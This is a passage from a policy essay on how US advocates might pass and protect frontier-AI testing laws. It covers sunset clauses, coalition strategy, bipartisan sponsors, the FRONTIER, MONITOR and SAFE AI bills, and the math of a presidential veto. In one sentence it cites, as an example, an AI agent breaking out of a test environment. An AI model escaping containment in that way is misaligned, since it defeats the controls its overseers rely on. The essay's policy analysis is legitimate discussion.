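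Foster argues that whether a policy's survival is worrying depends on why it survives. If people have seen how the policy works and changed their minds, its survival reflects public opinion. It is more worrying if groups that profit from the policy use their money to get around public opinion. Some methods that protect a useful AI testing program could also protect an auditing industry that sells worthless tests.

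These objections are stronger against some forms of protection than others. A government that must explain a repeal and hear from the public can still go ahead with it. Publishing test results also leaves a later government free to change its policy, but lets everyone see what it is giving up. A supermajority requirement is harder to defend because it lets a minority keep a rule that most legislators oppose. Supporters can reply that stability benefits everyone who has planned around a rule.

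### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It gives them a chance to remove outdated rules and can win votes from those unwilling to make a new rule permanent.

A law with a sunset clause expires if legislators do nothing. Its supporters have to win every renewal vote, whereas a permanent law's supporters mostly have to block repeal. Suppose a testing law needs renewal every five years and has an 80 percent chance each time. Its chance of surviving two renewals is 64 percent. A permanent law with a 2 percent yearly risk of repeal has an 82 percent chance of lasting the same ten years.

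A law can also expire when most legislators want to keep it. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed on October 1, 2025, because its renewal was in a temporary spending bill that was held up in a government shutdown. Congress revived it six weeks later. The law had been separate from the budget dispute until its expiration date forced supporters to find a bill to carry the renewal. A sunset clause can therefore tie a safety measure to a package years after the measure passed on its own.

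At other times a deadline has little effect. In *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, the National Taxpayers Union complains that programs often keep receiving money after their legal authorization expires. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, supports a bipartisan commission to review programs regularly and recommend whether to keep, reorganize or end them. The commission would still depend on legislators to act on its advice.

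Review clauses require officials to study a law but don't end it automatically, so the law doesn't expire by accident. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to recommend updates each year to definitions such as "frontier model." But legislators can ignore those recommendations, and an outdated definition may go unnoticed except by the companies it covers.

A law could combine the two approaches by putting an expiration date on its technical details but not on its basic duty. For example, an agency might have to replace a computing threshold every two years, and the old threshold would stay in force if the agency missed the deadline. This would prevent a sudden gap in testing, but an agency that wanted to weaken the law could still set the new threshold so high that no model reached it.

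## Whether advocates should keep AI safety apart from other causes

According to *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centers. This was probably the best opening in two years for people who want binding tests of frontier models. But much of the voter anger behind it was about data centers, jobs and the political influence of billionaires rather than such tests, and advocates disagree about whether to join forces with those causes or stay away from them.

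### Staying out of other causes

The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid may hit Earth, warns Congress, and then posts about zoning reform between hearings. People who hear both messages start to doubt the asteroid warning. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, because it involves regulating computing power, making companies liable and negotiating treaties. It objects to "hobby politics," meaning any politics the goal doesn't require, such as a safety researcher's opinions on immigration. It recommends that safety organizations take no position on unrelated subjects, that their best-known people keep such opinions to themselves, and that advocates look for allies in both parties.

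Bonomi's trade experiment supports this advice, since a speaker's views on abortion put off readers who disagreed and won over almost nobody who agreed.

Climate policy, the essay's main example, supports its case less well. The essay blames activists who took up every fashionable cause, but it also blames industries that spent billions over decades to make climate policy look left-wing. If companies with that much money want to make AI safety partisan, advocates' silence on immigration may only slow them down. The White House opposed Utah's frontier-safety bill even though it had a Republican sponsor and no diversity provisions.

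The advice also concerns what advocates say in public, which leaves open the harder question of whether they should accept other causes in a bill. Suppose a committee chair will support an AI testing bill only if it also funds retraining for laid-off workers. Retraining is a second cause, but accepting it may be the only way to get the tests.

### Building a broad coalition

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites another poll in which 56 percent considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, though more people named concerns such as corruption and the cost of living. The results are compatible because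 a voter can have many major concerns but only one most important issue. Neither poll measures how many people worry about catastrophes caused by frontier models.

Coalition builders conclude that AI safety needs help from causes voters already care about. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers." Tomorrow Together, a political action committee (PAC) that backs candidates who favor regulating both AI and data centers, backed the winner in all six races it spent money on. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats had a good year and a PAC can pick races its side is likely to win.

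The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, now uses the wider label "pro-human." Its head of US policy, Kleinman, responded to the election with the statement *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026). Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

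Newton warns that a movement this broad may not know what it wants. After 2016, members of both parties wanted to make social media "safe," but some meant less harassment, while others meant better privacy or fewer notifications for teenagers. Congress held years of angry hearings and passed almost nothing except a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced. With AI, people can disagree about even more kinds of harm. Anger at data centers is also a poor substitute for safety rules, because developers can build the same models in another state or country.

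A coalition can avoid some of this confusion by asking for less than its members want. In September 2026, organizations ranging from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the progressive Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal law that lets states go further. They described whistleblower protections and more rules on children's chatbots as worthwhile but left them out of their minimum demands. A short list gives opponents fewer items to attack, but it may also give each group's supporters less reason to call their senators.

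### Republican advocates and their own causes

Republicans who support AI safety usually have other reasons to distrust AI companies. Josh Hawley has also campaigned against chatbots that befriend children and against AI replacing workers. Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, objected to Congress overriding the states. Steve Bannon sees the industry as an unaccountable elite. These motives brought them to AI safety, so the movement could lose most of its Republican allies if it asked them to set aside their other causes.

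Their support became more visible in September 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. John Kennedy, who had co-sponsored the bipartisan law on refrigerants, planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch." But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of these bills to advance soon.

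In the House, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran joined the California Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill to require a reliable way of shutting AI systems down. A press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported the idea. Support that high is a reason to keep the measure separate from other causes, though people may like it less once they hear what it costs.

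Republicans can also write packages that Democrats would want to repeal. In December 2025 Marsha Blackburn outlined an AI bill that combined duties on frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks with protections for children and artists, and audits for bias based on people's political affiliation. Democrats might keep the rules for children but object to the audits, much as Republicans objected to Colorado's audits for racial bias. Whether a package survives therefore depends less on the sponsor's party than on whether the other party could accept each item.

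### Working through one party

Some advocates would give up on bipartisanship. One critic of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued in the comments that the movement should have joined the left, which already distrusted technology companies. The critic said that people who worried about AI but were "allergic to the left" went to work for the leading developers and helped start a race. The critic thought that, as part of the left, they would have been warier of the profit motive and opposed the companies from outside.

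A party that controls the government can pass a stronger law than a compromise would allow, as Democrats did for climate policy in 2022. Parts of that law survived a hostile Congress. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, a strong law that lasts four years might be worth more than a weak one that lasts twenty.

The essay's author replied that the left is an unreliable partner because many people on the left think AI doesn't work, which gives them little reason to prepare for superintelligence. Democrats in Congress are divided too. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrats won. Trump's veto is a more immediate obstacle, because even a united Democratic Party can't do alone in 2027 what it did in 2022.

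### Legislating before the public notices

Other arguments rest on the idea that an issue's prominence itself divides the parties. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators split more along party lines once a president took a position, even on subjects with little ideological content, such as space exploration. In 2021 the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that a "Secret Congress" still passes many bipartisan laws on subjects the public ignores. The National AI Initiative Act is a good example. Advocates who accept this theory would have written modest testing rules into law years ago, when few voters had an opinion.

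That opportunity is mostly gone. It also isn't clear that attention has hurt so far, since senators from both parties demanded a vote in September during a public panic about AI.

Quiet lawmaking also favors people who already have access to lawmakers. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws passed the House when few people were paying attention and failed once more people noticed it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If a weak law passes early, legislators may consider the problem solved. This is a serious drawback of relying on inertia to protect existing laws, because inertia also protects weak ones.

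### Refusing to separate safety from fairness

Many AI ethics researchers object to the distinction that all these strategies assume. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Later that year Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in Biden's White House, argued in *Science* that technical experts shouldn't decide alone which harms AI safety covers.

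On this view, when a hiring program rejects qualified Black applicants or an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, a company has run a system without knowing well enough what it would do. Audits, incident reports and liability can help with both problems. Dropping one to protect work on the other also harms people. When Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, some job applicants and tenants lost a protection they were about to get, whereas the catastrophes that frontier laws address haven't happened.

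But problems with the same origin can be handled under separate laws. Cars cause both crashes and pollution, and separate US agencies regulate the two under separate statutes. Testing AI for bias means comparing outcomes across groups at thousands of employers and landlords, while testing for loss of control means studying a handful of models, sometimes with classified information. Britain assigned these two kinds of work to different parts of government and continued both.

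Separation would be less even-handed in Washington. Trump would almost certainly veto a new federal rule on unintentional discrimination, so putting fairness in its own bill means postponing it until at least 2029. Advocates of separation should admit this delay rather than describe the split as a drafting choice. They can still reply that if the rule were added to a safety bill and Trump vetoed the whole bill, the rule wouldn't protect anyone from discrimination either.

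Joining the two movements would be hard in any case, because few people would ally with critics who link their ideas to eugenics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI descend from eugenics, and they traced some of the AI safety movement to the same ideas.

### Safetyists and accelerationists

Even if AI safety never becomes a fight between Democrats and Republicans, it may become one between "safetyists," who want to control or slow AI development, and "accelerationists," who want to speed it up. Both camps now have money. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the super PAC had declared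 no new donations for the latest quarter, while safety PACs had become a major source of funds.

Both parties have members on each side of this conflict, which may protect AI safety measures. Public First, a network that favors AI safeguards, has one PAC for Democrats called Jobs and Democracy and another for Republicans called Defending Our Values. Its founders evidently chose to tie safety to a different set of values for each party instead of using a single neutral message. This works as long as neither party's audience objects to the message given to the other.

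The rivalry could still do damage. A legislator who accepts help from one camp may find it awkward to vote with the other, and each camp can raise money by describing its opponents as a menace. There are also disagreements within the camps. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead.

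### Three bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that has changed most, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft also included provisions on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). FedScoop found that it included a prize or grant for broadening participation in AI research, which a later Republican administration might read as a diversity program.

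These additions caused less trouble than preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, in remarks carried by ArcaMax, praised the draft's bipartisanship and attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption.

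Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the change. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the new bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model would contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill kept a smaller form of preemption, which would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the think tank FAI.

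On November 19, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised version (Targeted News Service). The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Removing the education and fraud provisions evidently didn't drive Republicans away, but removing preemption may have, because many of them wanted it in return for new federal rules. The timing doesn't prove this, since the election also gave Democrats less reason to compromise.

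The table uses the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Main approach | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and tests before use inside or outside the company |
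| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues mention no rules on discrimination, jobs or data centers in any of the three. Advocates of separation have therefore largely got what they wanted, at least in the drafting. The provisions most likely to lose Republican votes are now safety provisions. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, whereas conservatives had praised Utah's bill partly because it created no new grounds for lawsuits. The Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities.

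Maloy, who represents Utah, is the only Republican sponsor of any of these bills. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her support suggests that some Republicans will accept a federal law without preemption, and may prefer one after the White House's intervention in their state.

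### What the veto changes

With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators if all vote, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans. A bill written only for Democrats has little chance of becoming law before January 2029 unless Trump signs it.

Trump might sign a frontier AI bill. Newton cites Hashim's prediction that one will pass in early 2027 and that Trump may sign it. The administration has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalize what the government already does. But in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, and his June order explicitly rejected mandatory licensing.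 He may like having informal power over companies without wanting a law that governs how he uses it.

Suppose a strong Democratic bill has a 5 percent chance of becoming law before 2029, and a weaker bill with Republican support has a 40 percent chance. The strong bill would have to be more than eight times as useful to be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they show why the partisan route is unattractive under a president from the other party. Under a Democratic president, the strong bill could be the likelier one to pass, and advocates who expect AI to develop slowly might reasonably wait.

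Waiting and the SAFE AI Act's timetable are both harder to justify for those who expect very powerful systems within two years. The commerce secretary would almost immediately be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, about four months before the next president took office. By then, companies would have had little time to adapt, and Congress could probably use the Congressional Review Act to overturn any standards the agency had issued as rules that autumn.

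A broad coalition with a short list of demands seems best suited to these conditions. The groups behind the September letter can draw on voters' anger about jobs and children without putting either subject in the bill, and they include conservatives who can talk to Republican senators. They will probably have to accept preemption, which most of them oppose, or lose some of the Republican votes they need.

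Advocates who keep AI safety apart from partisan causes may still need to attach it to a bill that both parties want. The National AI Initiative Act got past a veto as part of a defense bill with that kind of support, and a frontier-safety law might do the same.
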